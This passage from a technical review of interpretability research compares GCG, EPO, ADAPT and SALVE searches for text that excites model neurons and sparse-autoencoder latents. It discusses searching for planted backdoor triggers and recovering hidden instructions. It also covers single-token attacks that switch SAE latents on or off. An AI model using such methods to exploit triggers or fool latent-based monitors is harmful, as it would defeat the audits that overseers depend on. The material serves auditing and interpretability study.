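Cardoso and colleagues also examined why GCG does badly on some latents, starting with the gradient estimate. For 50 latents, they replayed recorded GCG runs and generated 128 new swaps at each step, half from a gradient shortlist of 1,024 tokens and half from the model's own predictions. They then checked which swaps raised the activation and where those tokens ranked by gradient.

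A token's rank within the shortlist barely predicted whether it would help. Helpful swaps were almost as common near the bottom as near the top, although the top ranks accounted for more than their share of the total gain because the few very large improvements tended to be there. When the team drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, those that helped were more likely to have good ranks. The gradient therefore seems able to roughly separate promising tokens from unpromising ones, but not to put the promising ones in order. This supports GCG's practice of sampling from a long shortlist instead of testing only the first few tokens.

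Many of the helpful swaps taken from the model's predictions had very good gradient ranks, but another cluster, mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, ranked at the very bottom. The gradient shortlist leaves these out, so GCG would never have tested them. The size of the cluster may partly reflect how often the model predicts punctuation, so it isn't evidence that swapping in punctuation usually helps. Still, a search that relies on the gradient alone will miss some useful tokens, which ADAPT's second source of candidates can supply.

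Next, the team measured how much the outcome depends on chance. They took 50 latents from the last three layers, favouring difficult ones, and ran GCG six times on each. Three runs started from one piece of natural text, written by a language model, and three from one string of random tokens. Among runs on the same latent that started from identical text, the median gap between the highest and lowest final activation was 20% of the latent's top dataset activation. If that top activation is 50, one run might end at 45 and another at 35 by chance alone. A range over only three runs probably understates the full spread, but these latents were harder than average, and easy ones may vary less.

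The starting text also mattered. The natural text led to a higher activation than the random tokens in 62% of cases, a modest advantage over the 50% expected by chance. But the comparison used only one example of each kind of text, and the team picked those two because they had the best and worst average results among six starting prompts in the main test. The experiment therefore shows that some starting points are better than others, but it is weak evidence that natural text is better in general.

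### How many runs to do

An auditor can compensate for an unreliable search by repeating it. If a fifth of runs on a target succeed, 14 independent runs give a 95% chance of at least one success and take about 19 minutes at 80 seconds each. If only one run in 20 succeeds, the same chance requires 59 runs, or nearly 80 minutes. The auditor won't know the success rate beforehand, and even many failures don't rule out a low one. After 60 failures in a row, the true rate could still be as high as 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

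This arithmetic assumes that the runs are independent. If only the random seed changes, GCG tests different swaps, but every run still starts from the same text, so a bad starting text may cause them all to fail. It is safer to vary the starting text too, using random tokens for some runs, and model-written text or corpus passages for others. Starting from the feature's top dataset examples may save time, but the results are then weaker evidence about whether the search could have found the pattern by itself.

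Anyone reporting a search should give the best string, the number of runs and the spread of their results. The best of 60 runs is likely to be higher than the best of six, so two features or two methods are comparable only if each had a similar number of runs. The spread also depends on which strings are included. All 60 of Thompson and colleagues' runs on the "example" neuron found a prompt that activated it, but among the more readable prompts, those with a cross-entropy below 5, the highest activation in each run ranged from 0 to 8.6. A researcher who did only one run and considered only readable prompts might have concluded that nothing activates this neuron.

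### Optimizing vectors and translating them into words

A recent comparison shows that repeating a token search doesn't help if the method is unsuited to the problem. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, instructed a model to love a certain animal and then had it continue sequences of numbers. The numbers look meaningless, but other researchers had found that training a second model on such data can give it the same preference, an effect known as subliminal learning. To recover the instruction from the numbers, Hu and colleagues searched for the instruction that makes the recorded sequences most likely.

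This is a useful test of search methods because the instruction that produced the numbers is known, and the team proved that no other instruction fits better given unlimited data. If a method doesn't find that instruction, the problem is therefore in its search and not in the objective.

The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, with four animals and five runs for each. The model's loss on the number sequences was 0.516 with its default instruction and 0.410 with the original one. GCG's strings lowered the loss to 0.470, closing more than 40% of the gap. But the strings were gibberish, and none of the 20 named the animal. With these strings as its instructions, the model chose the right animal only 7% of the time, about the same as with its default instruction.

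Two modern versions of the older token-blending approach reduced the loss a little further than GCG, to 0.461 and 0.452, but they also produced gibberish and never named the animal. In another search, GPT-5.4-mini wrote and revised the instructions itself. Its prompts were readable but generic, never named the animal, and didn't lower the loss at all.

The team's own method, SALVE, first replaces the instruction with 128 vectors that don't have to match any tokens, known as a soft prompt, and improves them by ordinary gradient descent. It then prompts the model to repeat its instructions, so that the model puts the meaning of the vectors into words. The model often replies with something generic such as "You are a helpful assistant", so SALVE samples many sentences, measures the loss with each one as the instruction, and keeps the best four to extend. This is beam search over sentences instead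 of tokens.

SALVE lowered the loss to 0.437 and named the animal in 18 of 20 runs. One of its prompts for the cat data describes an assistant "with a profound love for cats". Most of this success comes from the soft prompt and its translation rather than the beam search. Picking the best of an equal number of complete answers also succeeded in 18 runs, and LARGO, an earlier method that translates soft prompts without a beam search, succeeded in 17.

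The task suited SALVE because the hidden instruction was an idea that a model can easily express in a sentence. The signal available to the token searches was also unusually faint. On other data, where the replies openly reflected the instruction, several token searches found prompts related to it.

In principle, SALVE could also look for text that excites an internal feature, because it works with almost any objective that can train the vectors and score the sentences. Hu and colleagues didn't try this, and it may work poorly for two reasons. The vectors that Baeumel and colleagues optimized for BERT's neurons were not close to any real word, so words may not be able to express what such vectors contain. Translating the vectors into fluent sentences is also likely to lose exact spellings, which an auditor needs when a backdoor responds to a particular password.

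## Deciding how readable the trigger must be

A search that scores strings only by their effect usually ends in gibberish, because readable strings are a tiny fraction of all possible strings and the objective does not favour them. GCG's results typically mix languages, scripts, punctuation and pieces of words. A researcher who wants readable text has to build that preference into the search. Doing so usually weakens the effect, because the string that activates a target most is seldom one a person would write.

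### How EPO sets the price of fluency

EPO, the method that Thompson and colleagues developed from GCG, gives a string *t* the score

*L*(*t*) = *f*(*t*) − *λC*(*t*)

Here *f*(*t*) is the target's value, *C*(*t*) is the string's mean cross-entropy per token, and *λ* is the weight on cross-entropy. If *λ* is 2, a swap that raises the cross-entropy by 1 must raise the target's value by more than 2 to improve the score.

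The best price differs between targets and depends on how odd a string the researcher is willing to read. EPO therefore uses eight values of *λ* at once, from 0.1 to 10, each nearly twice the one before. With the published settings, it runs as follows:

1. Start with eight strings of 12 random tokens.
2. Make 32 variants of each string, using the same gradient shortlist and single swaps as GCG. This gives 256 candidates.
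3. Score every candidate with each of the eight values of *λ*, and keep the best candidate for each value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 300 rounds, which takes about 200 seconds on one graphics processor.
5. Every 30 rounds, restart. Pick a *λ* at random between 0.667 and 6, keep the string that scores best with it, and discard the other seven.

The gradient in step 2 covers the penalty as well as the target, so the shortlist already favours tokens that fit the sentence. In step 3, a variant of one string can replace a different string, and one candidate can fill several places. Thompson and colleagues got substantially worse results when they selected eight different candidates instead. The restarts discard most of the progress, but within about ten rounds the strings are usually better than before at every level of fluency.

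The result is a Pareto frontier, a set of strings in which none beats another on both fluency and effect. The researcher chooses from it after the run instead of guessing the right *λ* beforehand.

### What readability costs

Thompson and colleagues' frontier for the next word "dog" shows the trade-off. The last column compares the probability of "dog" with that of the most likely other word.

| String | Perplexity | Cross-entropy | Logit difference | Probability ratio |
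|---|---|---|---|---|
| animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a | 72 | 4.28 | −1.58 | 0.2 |
| … quickly startle your | 91 | 4.51 | 0.97 | 2.6 |
| … quickly rile your | 94 | 4.54 | 1.13 | 3.1 |
| canine not running is shown by 1. >The | 208 | 5.34 | 3.24 | 26 |
| canine not running and shown by 1. >The | 341 | 5.83 | 3.59 | 36 |
| canine not running="{{ shown standing1. > The | 6,718 | 8.81 | 4.57 | 97 |
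| canine reading Bh triv … The | 18,840 | 9.84 | 4.62 | 101 |

Among these seven strings, a *λ* of 10 selects "startle your", a *λ* of 1 selects the fourth string and a *λ* of 0.1 selects the sixth. From the first string to the fourth, perplexity roughly triples, while "dog" goes from a fifth as likely as its rival to 26 times as likely. From the fourth to the last, perplexity rises ninetyfold, but the ratio of the two words' probabilities rises only fourfold. A researcher who requires fairly predictable text therefore loses little of the effect here.

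However, "canine not running is shown by 1. >The" is hardly English, even though its cross-entropy is below 6, which is within the normal range for passages of this length. Only the first three strings read like part of a sentence, and even those begin with the French word for "animals".

The trade-off between activation and readability differs for other targets. A neuron in layer 12 of Pythia-12B reached an activation of 4.61 at a perplexity of 57, which is two-thirds of the highest activation found at any perplexity. A neuron in layer 2 reached less than 40% of its highest activation at a perplexity of 82, and reached the highest only at a perplexity above 150,000. The team ran EPO only once on each neuron, so some of this difference may be due to chance.

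### Changing several words together

Searches that swap one token at a time can get stuck, as the previous section explained. A fluency penalty makes this more likely because changing only one word of a correct sentence often makes it ungrammatical. Graham and colleagues designed their two versions of EPO to change several words at once.

EPO-Assist shows GPT-4o the current strings, ranked by activation, and asks it to write grammatical paraphrases of the best ones and to try different guesses about what activates the latent. GPT-4o receives no description of the latent. EPO-Assist then adds GPT-4o's suggestions to the population and continues the gradient search.

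EPO-Inpainting uses LLaDA to rewrite the text around the tokens that contribute most to the target, replacing about 20 tokens in a 36-token string. This version needs an activation for each token, so the team couldn't use it when the target was the next word of a story.

Both additions take little time. An ordinary EPO step took about 1.05 seconds on Gemma 2 2B, so a 150-step run took about 158 seconds. At the average times the team measured, LLaDA would add roughly 6 seconds to such a run and GPT-4o about 20.

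The gains over plain EPO are modest. On about 100 latents from Gemma 2 2B, counting only strings with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, EPO-Assist reached a higher activation than EPO on 57% and a lower one on 38%. The 95% confidence interval for its win rate is 47% to 66%, so the advantage could be due to chance. EPO-Inpainting's win rate was 60%, with an interval of 51% to 70%. Measured by mean activation over the string instead of the maximum, EPO-Assist and EPO were nearly tied, at 48.5% to 47.5%, and EPO-Inpainting led EPO by only 53.5% to 46.5%.

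EPO-Assist did better on the stories, where it beat EPO 68.8% of the time. It also used the target word in only 2 of the 20 stories the team inspected, compared with 8 for EPO.

The choice of helper model also mattered. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the sentences were more fluent, with a mean cross-entropy of 5.4 compared with 8.5, but had a slightly weaker effect on the next word. But when Graham and colleagues counted only sentences with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, the version with the smaller model won 60% of the time because more of its sentences qualified. A fluency limit can therefore change which method looks stronger.

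### EPO against GCG

The same issue complicates the comparison between EPO and GCG. As the previous section noted, EPO won on 92.4% of latents in Graham and colleagues' test, but GCG won on 63.2% in the test by Cardoso and colleagues. The two teams set up their tests very differently:

| | Graham and colleagues | Cardoso and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Strings that count | Cross-entropy from 3 to 9 | All |
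| Strings GCG works on at once | 1 | 6, independently |
| Strings EPO works on at once | 8 | 6, in one shared population |
| Rounds | 150 | 50 |
| String length in tokens | 36 | 10 for GCG, 8 to 15 for EPO |
| Where the activation is measured | Highest on any token | Last token |

The fluency filter excluded most of GCG's strings and left none for about a fifth of the latents. But the filter can't fully explain EPO's advantage over GCG, because averaged over all strings, fluent or not, EPO's activations were 3.33 times the top dataset activation and GCG's were 2.18 times.

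The search budgets probably explain much of the rest. Graham and colleagues ran GCG as EPO with a population of one. If each string had the same number of variants per round, EPO tested eight times as many candidates. Cardoso and colleagues gave both methods the same number of strings and variants, but EPO used part of that budget to optimize for fluency, which they didn't count in their ranking.

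The optimisation target also matters. When Graham and colleagues maximised the mean activation, GCG beat EPO on 68.4% of latents, even with the fluency filter. They noticed a cluster of GCG strings with fairly low cross-entropy and high mean activations. This may be because repeating an effective word raises the mean activation and makes the text more predictable.

Neither result shows that one algorithm is better at searching. A fairer test would give both the same number of candidates and compare the activations they achieve at each level of cross-entropy.

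### Do readable triggers explain more?

Graham and colleagues (ICLR 2026) build their benchmark around fluent text. They argue that fluent triggers are more likely to appear once a model is in use and are harder to detect. They also expect such triggers to reveal more about the model's mechanisms and to represent patterns that apply more widely.

Cardoso and colleagues doubt that fluency matters when the aim is to understand a latent. Fluent text helps attacks on models get past filters that block gibberish, but a researcher studying a latent faces no such filter. They think a fluency penalty might still help, either by guiding the search away from poor local optima or by making the resulting strings easier to interpret.

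Researchers tested whether a readability penalty helps the search by running GCG on 50 latents, most of them difficult, with the penalty *λ* set to 0.3, 1, 3 and 9. Higher penalties led to lower activations across the whole set.

To test whether it helps interpretation, three raters, one of them an author, judged strings for those 50 latents and ten easier ones. For each latent, they saw an explanation written by the authors, the top dataset examples, and three strings in random order, one each from GCG, GCG with a *λ* of 1, and ADAPT. They rated each string from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matched the dataset examples). The raters agreed moderately well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

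The penalty made no significant difference to GCG's ratings. The ratings did correlate with activation, at 0.645 for plain GCG. The raters could interpret most of the strings that beat the top dataset example, even though the search did not encourage readable text. An ungrammatical string can still have an obvious theme, as "Stark magnet" does.

This is good evidence against assuming that gibberish is uninformative, but the raters could see the explanation. Recognising a pattern is easier than working it out from the strings alone, as someone studying an unexplained latent must do. A correlation of 0.645 also leaves more than half of the variation in ratings unexplained, and the link was less clear among strings with low activations. With *λ* set to 1, the penalty may have been too weak to change the text much, because the 50 difficult latents came from the last three layers, where activations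 tend to be largest.

ADAPT's strings received significantly higher ratings than those from either version of GCG. ADAPT includes a fluency penalty, which starts near zero and rises along an S-shaped curve to a maximum of 3, so it hardly affects the early search. The experiment can't show whether the higher ratings come from this late penalty, from the tokens that ADAPT takes from the model's own predictions, or from ADAPT's higher activations.

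The two teams directly disagree only about whether fluent triggers are more revealing. Graham and colleagues cite earlier work for that claim but didn't test it. Cardoso and colleagues have data, but only from one small model. The ratings don't show whether fluent triggers are more likely to appear in real use.

In *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, Saini, Tang and Liu (2026) used EPO to search for eight-token prompts that would move a model away from flattery. They represented flattery as the difference between the model's average activations on flattering and non-flattering text. They did the same for hallucination and for a preference for short-term rewards. Here too, the most effective prompts were often incoherent, with fragmentary text or a mix of several languages. Starting from a natural phrase such as "Please answer honestly", instead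 of random tokens, gave more fluent prompts with little loss of effect. This is a simple alternative to a heavier penalty, but it makes the search depend on the researcher's first guess.

### Why low perplexity can stop meaning readable

Graham and colleagues found that cross-entropy closely tracks human judgements of fluency. They asked five people to rate 80 sentences from their story task, and lower cross-entropy went with higher average ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Saini and colleagues, however, decline to treat cross-entropy as a measure of readability and use it only to measure how far a prompt is from the model's training text.

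These findings are compatible. The 80 sentences came from several methods and ranged from natural prose to nonsense, which makes a high correlation easier to get. That correlation is weaker evidence about whether a string with a cross-entropy of 4 is more readable than one with a cross-entropy of 5. A search is much more likely to expose the measure's errors, because it tests tens of thousands of strings and keeps the ones with the best scores. Some of those strings will be readable, but others will have good scores only because the measure is wrong about them.

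Cross-entropy measures how predictable a string is, and the most predictable strings aren't the most natural. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, demonstrate this with models that researchers commonly judge by the perplexity of the text they write. If *G* is the distribution of the generated text and *R* is the model that scores it, the average cross-entropy of a whole passage is

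*H*(*G*) + *D*(*G*‖*R*)

*H*(*G*) is the entropy of the generated text, which measures its variety, and *D*(*G*‖*R*) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the generated text differs from text from *R*. A generator that copies *R* perfectly brings *D* down to zero but keeps all of *R*'s variety, so it scores worse than one that always writes the single passage to which *R* assigns the highest probability. A fluency penalty likewise pulls a search towards the most predictable string instead of a typical one.

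Franca and Tong also built generators that need no training. One cycles through the 64 most common tokens in a text collection. Its output had a perplexity of 29.4, lower than the 56.9 for real text from the same collection and lower than that of every trained model they tested on it. The output is meaningless, but once the list repeats, the scoring model can predict each token by copying from the previous cycle.

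Perplexity can also be high for well-formed text and low for repetitive text. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) compares several continuations written by language models. A repetitive passage and a very simple sentence had the lowest perplexities, while a well-formed sentence that used "carrot" to describe a sound had the highest. New words raise perplexity most in short sentences, where there is little context to predict them.

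Optimized triggers are short, so a single surprising token can raise their mean cross-entropy considerably. A token with a cross-entropy of 12 adds 1 to the mean of a 12-token string but only about 0.33 to that of a 36-token string. A limit that suits one length may therefore be too strict or too loose for another. Penalizing cross-entropy also discourages rare words, including ones that explain what a latent responds to.

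Researchers can limit the damage in several ways:

- **Set a lower limit as well as an upper one.** Graham and colleagues reject strings with a cross-entropy below 3, since very low values often mean that a word is repeating.
- **Penalise only the excess.** ADAPT allows the user to set a threshold, so that a string pays nothing until its cross-entropy exceeds that value. With a threshold of 6, the search gains nothing by making a string with a cross-entropy of 4 even more predictable.
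- **Score fluency with a larger model.** Thompson and colleagues found that this made the strings easier for people to understand, though it costs more. The larger model has to use the same tokens as the model under study, so that gradients from both apply to the same swaps.

None of these replaces reading the strings. A person can tell at a glance that a list of common words isn't a sentence.

### When to ask for readable text

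Readability matters most when an auditor wants to know how a model will behave with ordinary users. People rarely type anything like "canine reading Bh triv", so a fault that only such strings can trigger is unlikely to come up by accident. Users are more likely to type something close to a fluent trigger, and developers can write variations on it to see how widely the fault extends. It therefore makes sense to accept somewhat lower activation in exchange for fluency.

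For explaining a feature, the evidence favours reaching a high activation first and adding a readability penalty late or not at all. EPO's frontier helps because researchers can compare its strings. If the same theme runs from the readable end to the gibberish end, they can be more confident that this theme activates the feature. If the theme changes, the feature may respond to more than one thing.

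A prompt meant only to change a model's behaviour, like those of Saini and colleagues, can be unreadable as long as it works on new inputs. The researchers checked this by measuring their prompts' effect on questions held back from the search.

When an auditor suspects a backdoor, whether to penalize unreadable text depends on what the planted trigger might look like, which the auditor usually doesn't know. The penalty helps if the trigger is a topic or a kind of sentence, such as a recent news headline, but it steers the search away from the trigger if that is a random-looking password. An auditor who can't rule out either kind should run some searches with the penalty and some without it.

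## Interpreting a feature from the text that excites it

When a search finds a string that strongly activates a feature, it shows only that this particular string has that effect. An explanation such as "this neuron responds to examples" also predicts how the feature will respond to untested text, and strong activation alone is poor support for that prediction.

### The "example" neuron

The most detailed case study is of the neuron that responded to "exmaple". It is neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B, or L10.N5 for short. From their 60 runs on it, Thompson and colleagues listed 14 strings. Eleven of them end as follows:

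| End of the string | Type of cue | Cross-entropy | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| specific frequency, so for example | Ordinary phrase | 3.48 | 7.34 |
| domain or path. ex. if | Ordinary phrase | 3.49 | 6.29 |
| primary focus in parentheses (eg | Ordinary phrase | 4.95 | 5.93 |
| … ejemplo | Spanish for "example" | 9.66 | 7.64 |
| email-address Exsample | Misspelling | 3.89 | 5.04 |
| Source (For exampl, | Misspelling | 6.85 | 8.06 |
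| previous price (ie example, if | Several cues together | 3.81 | 6.71 |
| for EX'd example | Several cues together | 7.25 | 8.85 |
| percentage omissions, example f.ie. | Several cues together | 8.02 | 7.43 |
| used number (so for example | Ordinary phrase after garbled text | 7.68 | 10.13 |
| KKril%). example, | Ordinary word after garbled text | 8.16 | 10.16 |

The common theme is giving examples, and the variety of the triggers makes this interpretation convincing. A neuron that detected the spelling "example" would not respond to "eg" or "ejemplo", and one that detected odd spelling would not respond to "so for example".

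The theme is clear partly because the team pooled so many runs. The least successful run peaked at 2.4, in the range where many kinds of text excite the neuron.

Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that much of this could also have come from a corpus. The triggers covered the same range of activation and fluency as the 64 strongest passages from the Pile, and extended to higher activations and stranger text. The search added strings that combine several cues, such as "ie example, if", which people have little reason to write.

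### What stacked cues suggest about the circuit

Thompson and colleagues interpret these combinations as a sign that the neuron responds to several phrases and activates more strongly when more than one is present. This fits how a neuron computes its activation, *f*(*w* · *x* + *b*), where *x* is the input from the residual stream, *w* and *b* are learned, and *f* leaves large positive values almost unchanged. One earlier part of the model might detect "example" and another "i.e.", with each adding a vector to the residual stream that lines up with *w*. Their contributions would add up, so a string with both cues would activate the neuron more than a string with only one.

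In a post about the paper, Thompson and colleagues report that "example f.ie." excites the neuron more than "f. example", "f.ex." or "i.e" does. The published activations support this less strongly than the report suggests, because the text before the cue also affects the activation. The string ending in "example f.ie." reached 7.43, while two strings ending in "so for example" reached 7.34 and 10.13, a difference of 2.8 between strings with the same final words. The strongest strings on the list also don't combine cues.

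A fairer test would keep the opening fixed and vary only the cues. If the neuron's activation were 0 with neither cue, 4 with "example" alone and 3 with "i.e." alone, an activation of about 7 with both would suggest that the cues contribute separately and their effects add up. An activation of about 4 would suggest a single detector that either cue can trigger. An activation well above 7 would suggest that some part of the model responds to the combination itself.

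The openings of the strings may also contain a cue. Four of the 14 listed strings, including the two strongest, contain "percent", "percentage" or a percent sign. Thompson and colleagues don't discuss this, and it may be a coincidence, but a researcher could test it by replacing those terms and measuring again.

### Finding which words matter

Thompson and colleagues automated this kind of replacement. For each position in a trigger, they used the gradient to shortlist 32 other tokens, tried each one in that position and recorded how far the activation fell. They then plotted the largest and smallest falls for every token in the trigger.

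Suppose a trigger produces an activation of 10. Replacing "example" with each of the 32 alternatives gives activations between 0.5 and 3, a fall of 7 to 9.5. Even the best substitute loses most of the effect, so this particular word is important. Replacing "percent" gives activations between 4 and 9.8, a fall of 0.2 to 6. This word hardly matters, since at least one substitute works almost as well, but some other words in that position interfere.

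The team used this to compare neurons in different layers. A neuron in layer 2 depended on the tokens near the end of the prompt, while one in layer 12 and especially one in layer 17 also depended on earlier words.

The method can miss important words when one can make up for the loss of another. If either "ie" or "example" is enough to excite a neuron, replacing one leaves the other in place, so the activation barely falls and both words look unimportant. Replacing them together solves this but takes far more computation. Testing single replacements in a 12-token string takes 12 × 32 = 384 runs of the model, while testing every pair of positions with every pair of substitutes takes 67,584, almost as many as a full EPO search.

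A large fall in activation can also be ambiguous, because the replacement may remove something the neuron depends on or introduce something that suppresses it. Trying several neutral words in the same position helps to distinguish the two.

### A neuron that stays unclear

A high activation may reveal little about what a neuron does. Thompson and colleagues could not explain L3.N1000, a neuron in layer 3, although their search found strings that excited it more than any passage in the corpus, where its highest activation was 4.6. Substitution on six of these strings showed that the neuron depends very heavily on the last few tokens, which is common in early layers. But those tokens had no obvious connection, and the team concluded that the search gave only a little evidence about the neuron's function.

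A feature may have no single description. Baeumel and colleagues found that, in 99.7% of cases in their experiment on BERT, the word closest to a neuron's optimized vector was not the word that activated the neuron most. When they optimized for 250 to 450 neurons together, the vectors came close to words with a recognizable meaning. This is less surprising given that they chose each group because one word strongly activated its neurons. Still, the contrast suggests that a word's meaning is spread over many neurons, and that optimizing for one neuron may not reveal a clear theme.

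### Checking published feature descriptions

SAE latents should be easier to interpret than neurons. The public website Neuronpedia provides top dataset examples and an automatically written description for many latents. Graham and colleagues tested whether a search could find text that activates a latent more strongly than these examples and descriptions suggest.

They selected 205 latents by hand from the later layers of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and rated each one low, medium or high on three properties: how often it fires, how wide a variety of words excites it, and whether it fires on single tokens or across whole passages. They found at least two latents for each of the 27 possible combinations of ratings. They left out latents that fire on more than 2% of tokens or fewer than 0.001%. The set therefore covers many kinds of latent but is not a random sample.

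For comparison, GPT-4o received each latent's description and top dataset examples and wrote text meant to activate that latent. Within the fluency limits described earlier, EPO reached a higher activation than GPT-4o on 97.3% of latents. Its win rate against the top dataset examples was 95.1%.

These percentages probably cover fewer latents than the benchmark contains. The paper's appendix gives results for the 102 Gemma latents alone, and they match the main results except that the second figure is 95.9%. GPT-4o produced text within the fluency limits for only 75 of those latents, so 97.3% is 73 wins out of 75. The margin is still decisive, but it comes from only one small model.

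The comparison also favoured EPO, which measured the latent's activation on thousands of candidates and kept the best. GPT-4o wrote about six texts per latent and got no feedback on how well they worked. The result shows that measuring the activation helps, but a language model given the same feedback might also do well.

GPT-4o's qualifying texts averaged only 0.45 times the latent's top dataset activation, even though it had both the description and the examples. Misleading descriptions caused some of the low scores. Neuronpedia's description of one latent misled GPT-4o, because the latent mostly fires on the number "1", as EPO's strings showed. Another latent's top dataset examples suggested that it responds to current celebrities, but EPO activated it more strongly with references to famous people from the past.

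A trigger can refute a description more easily than it can support one. If a latent responds strongly to even one historical figure, it doesn't respond only to current celebrities. But it may not respond to fame in general, since profession, nationality or the form of the name could also explain the response. Graham and colleagues present these two latents as illustrations and don't report how often Neuronpedia's descriptions are wrong.

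### When the strongest inputs are not typical

A feature's top dataset examples can suggest a clear meaning that disappears in another dataset. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with four text collections: questions from Quora, two sets of Wikipedia sentences, and sentences from online novels. For neuron 221 in BERT's last layer, the top Quora sentences were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences in one of the Wikipedia sets described events and began with a date, and those from the novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

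The team then judged sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sentences had been chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that strongly activated a neuron, but in only 14% of the sets drawn at random. Across the four collections, each neuron averaged 2.5 distinct patterns. Anyone using only one collection would probably have settled on a single confident explanation.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences in its activation space. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region, and within a region, sentences on similar subjects lie close together. The sentences furthest along almost any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours with a shared theme, even if the direction has nothing to do with that theme. People's readiness to see patterns also contributed. One annotator reported 23 patterns in 40 sets, and another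 reported 40 in 25.

Some directions did have a consistent meaning across collections. For each neuron and each common word, the team sorted sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether the word became steadily more or less frequent from the lowest group to the highest. It did for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single collection, but for only 1.9% in all four. Chance would produce such a trend in 1.7% of pairs in one collection and almost never in four, so the trends found in all four are probably real, though far rarer than one collection would suggest.

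Optimized triggers avoid part of this problem because the search doesn't draw on a fixed collection of texts. But strings from one run can also share a theme merely because they are near-copies of each other, so the theme should recur in runs from unrelated starting texts.

Even a theme found in every run may describe only the feature's most extreme behaviour. If most of L10.N5's activations on ordinary text are below 5, "responds to examples" is a poor description of its usual role, even though it correctly describes the peak. The moderately activating strings on EPO's frontier don't show typical behaviour either, because the search selected them for the strongest activation possible at their level of fluency. To see typical behaviour, the researcher needs a random sample of corpus passages from each range of activation.

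### High activation along a random direction

A search can also strongly activate directions that there is no reason to think are meaningful. Thompson and colleagues chose 50 random directions in each of seven layers and ran EPO on all 350. To illustrate how far EPO outperformed random prompts, they note that reaching a value 7.5 standard deviations above the mean would take "around one trillion draws" from a normal distribution.

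This figure is too low. A normally distributed value has about a 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance of being more than 7.5 standard deviations above its mean, so one such value would take about 31 trillion draws on average. One trillion draws corresponds to about 7 standard deviations. Both numbers are rough because the team estimated the spread from 1,024 random prompts per direction, far too few to show whether the extreme values follow a normal distribution.

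The correction strengthens their point that the search is far more efficient than random sampling. EPO tests roughly 77,000 strings. If the activations were normally distributed, the highest activation among that many random prompts would be only about 4.3 standard deviations above the mean.

But if a search can raise the activation this far along a random direction, doing so along a chosen direction is no evidence that the model uses that direction. Finding a theme in the strings isn't enough evidence either. In Bolukbasi and colleagues' test, both annotators found a pattern in 82% of the sets for random directions, slightly more than for real neurons.

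Cardoso and colleagues see optimization as a protection against false explanations, since methods that rely on correlation can produce plausible ones even for a network with random weights. But optimization shows only that the text causes the activation, not that the activation affects what the model does next. A researcher can test for that effect by steering.

As a control, a researcher can run the same search on the chosen direction and on perhaps 20 random directions from the same layer. Someone who doesn't know which strings came from which direction then judges them. If the chosen direction doesn't produce a clearer or more consistent theme than the random ones, its apparent meaning may come from the search and the reader's interpretation. The control works best if the random directions are about as easy to excite as the chosen one.

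### How unusual text affects SAE latents

Optimized triggers are often odd, and odd text can change which latents fire. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on simple stories without spelling mistakes, then added typos to new stories. With a typo in every word, nearly 30% more latents fired in layer 6 than on the clean text. More latents also fired in Llama 3.1 8B when they added typos to exam questions. They call the extra latents spurious because the typos did not change the content of the text.

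Some latents fire because the text is garbled, which makes it harder to interpret a latent from a garbled trigger. A simple check is to garble unrelated text in the same way. If a latent fires on "exmaple" but not on "tempalte", it is probably not just a response to typos.

Suresh and colleagues also propose a score for how unusual the model's activations are, which they call the energy:

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / *s* + *z*₁ log((1 − *p*₁)/*p*₁) + *z*₂ log((1 − *p*₂)/*p*₂) + …

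The first term is the squared error between the activation vector *h* and *ĥ*, the autoencoder's approximation of it, divided by *s*, the median squared error on the autoencoder's training text. The remaining terms add up the latents' activations *z*, giving more weight to latents that seldom fire. *p* is the share of training examples on which a latent is active. A latent active on one example in 1,000 has a weight of 6.9, while one active on half of them has a weight of zero.

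A high energy on a trigger would be a reason for caution. If the first term is large, the autoencoder describes the activations badly, so the value of any one latent is less informative. The team tested the score on typos and on prompts that defeat safety training, but not on triggers optimized for individual latents.

A single token can switch a latent on or off. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, adapted GCG to replace or add one token in a short prompt. In their main test, on Gemma 2 9B, they could manipulate over 60% of the latents they selected, and about 90% when trying to switch a latent off. The model still seemed to represent the subject of the prompt. Probes trained to detect the subject, such as whether a headline was about business, missed it at most 4.5 percentage points more often after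 the change.

Ordinary edits had a much smaller effect on individual latents. When GPT-4.1-mini replaced one word with a synonym, the set of most active latents changed by about 30%, but none of the latents the team was tracking switched on or off. So the failures that Li and colleagues found with GCG are real, but finding them takes a search, and they may seldom occur in normal text. An optimized trigger also comes from a search, so it may exploit one of these weaknesses. If it does, it should stop working after small changes that preserve its apparent theme.

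### Testing the explanation on fresh text

The most direct test of an explanation is to write new text from it and see whether the feature fires. *SAEExplainer* (2026) does this for SAE latents by prompting a language model to write varied, natural sentences of 15 to 30 words that match a latent's description and should activate it strongly.

If the sentences don't activate the latent, the description may be wrong, or the latent may respond to only some of the text that fits the description. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separated these possibilities by leaving out the description. They showed GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activated a latent, asked for ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages activated it. In early trials, adding an automatically written description made the new passages less likely to activate the latent,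 apparently because some descriptions were too general. This result is consistent with GPT-4o's poor results on Graham and colleagues' latents.

Most of the 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability also responded to most of the new passages, but 82 responded to half or fewer, including 23 that responded to a fifth or fewer. Flaws in the new passages do not explain these failures, because human judges rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate the latent indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of those that activated it.

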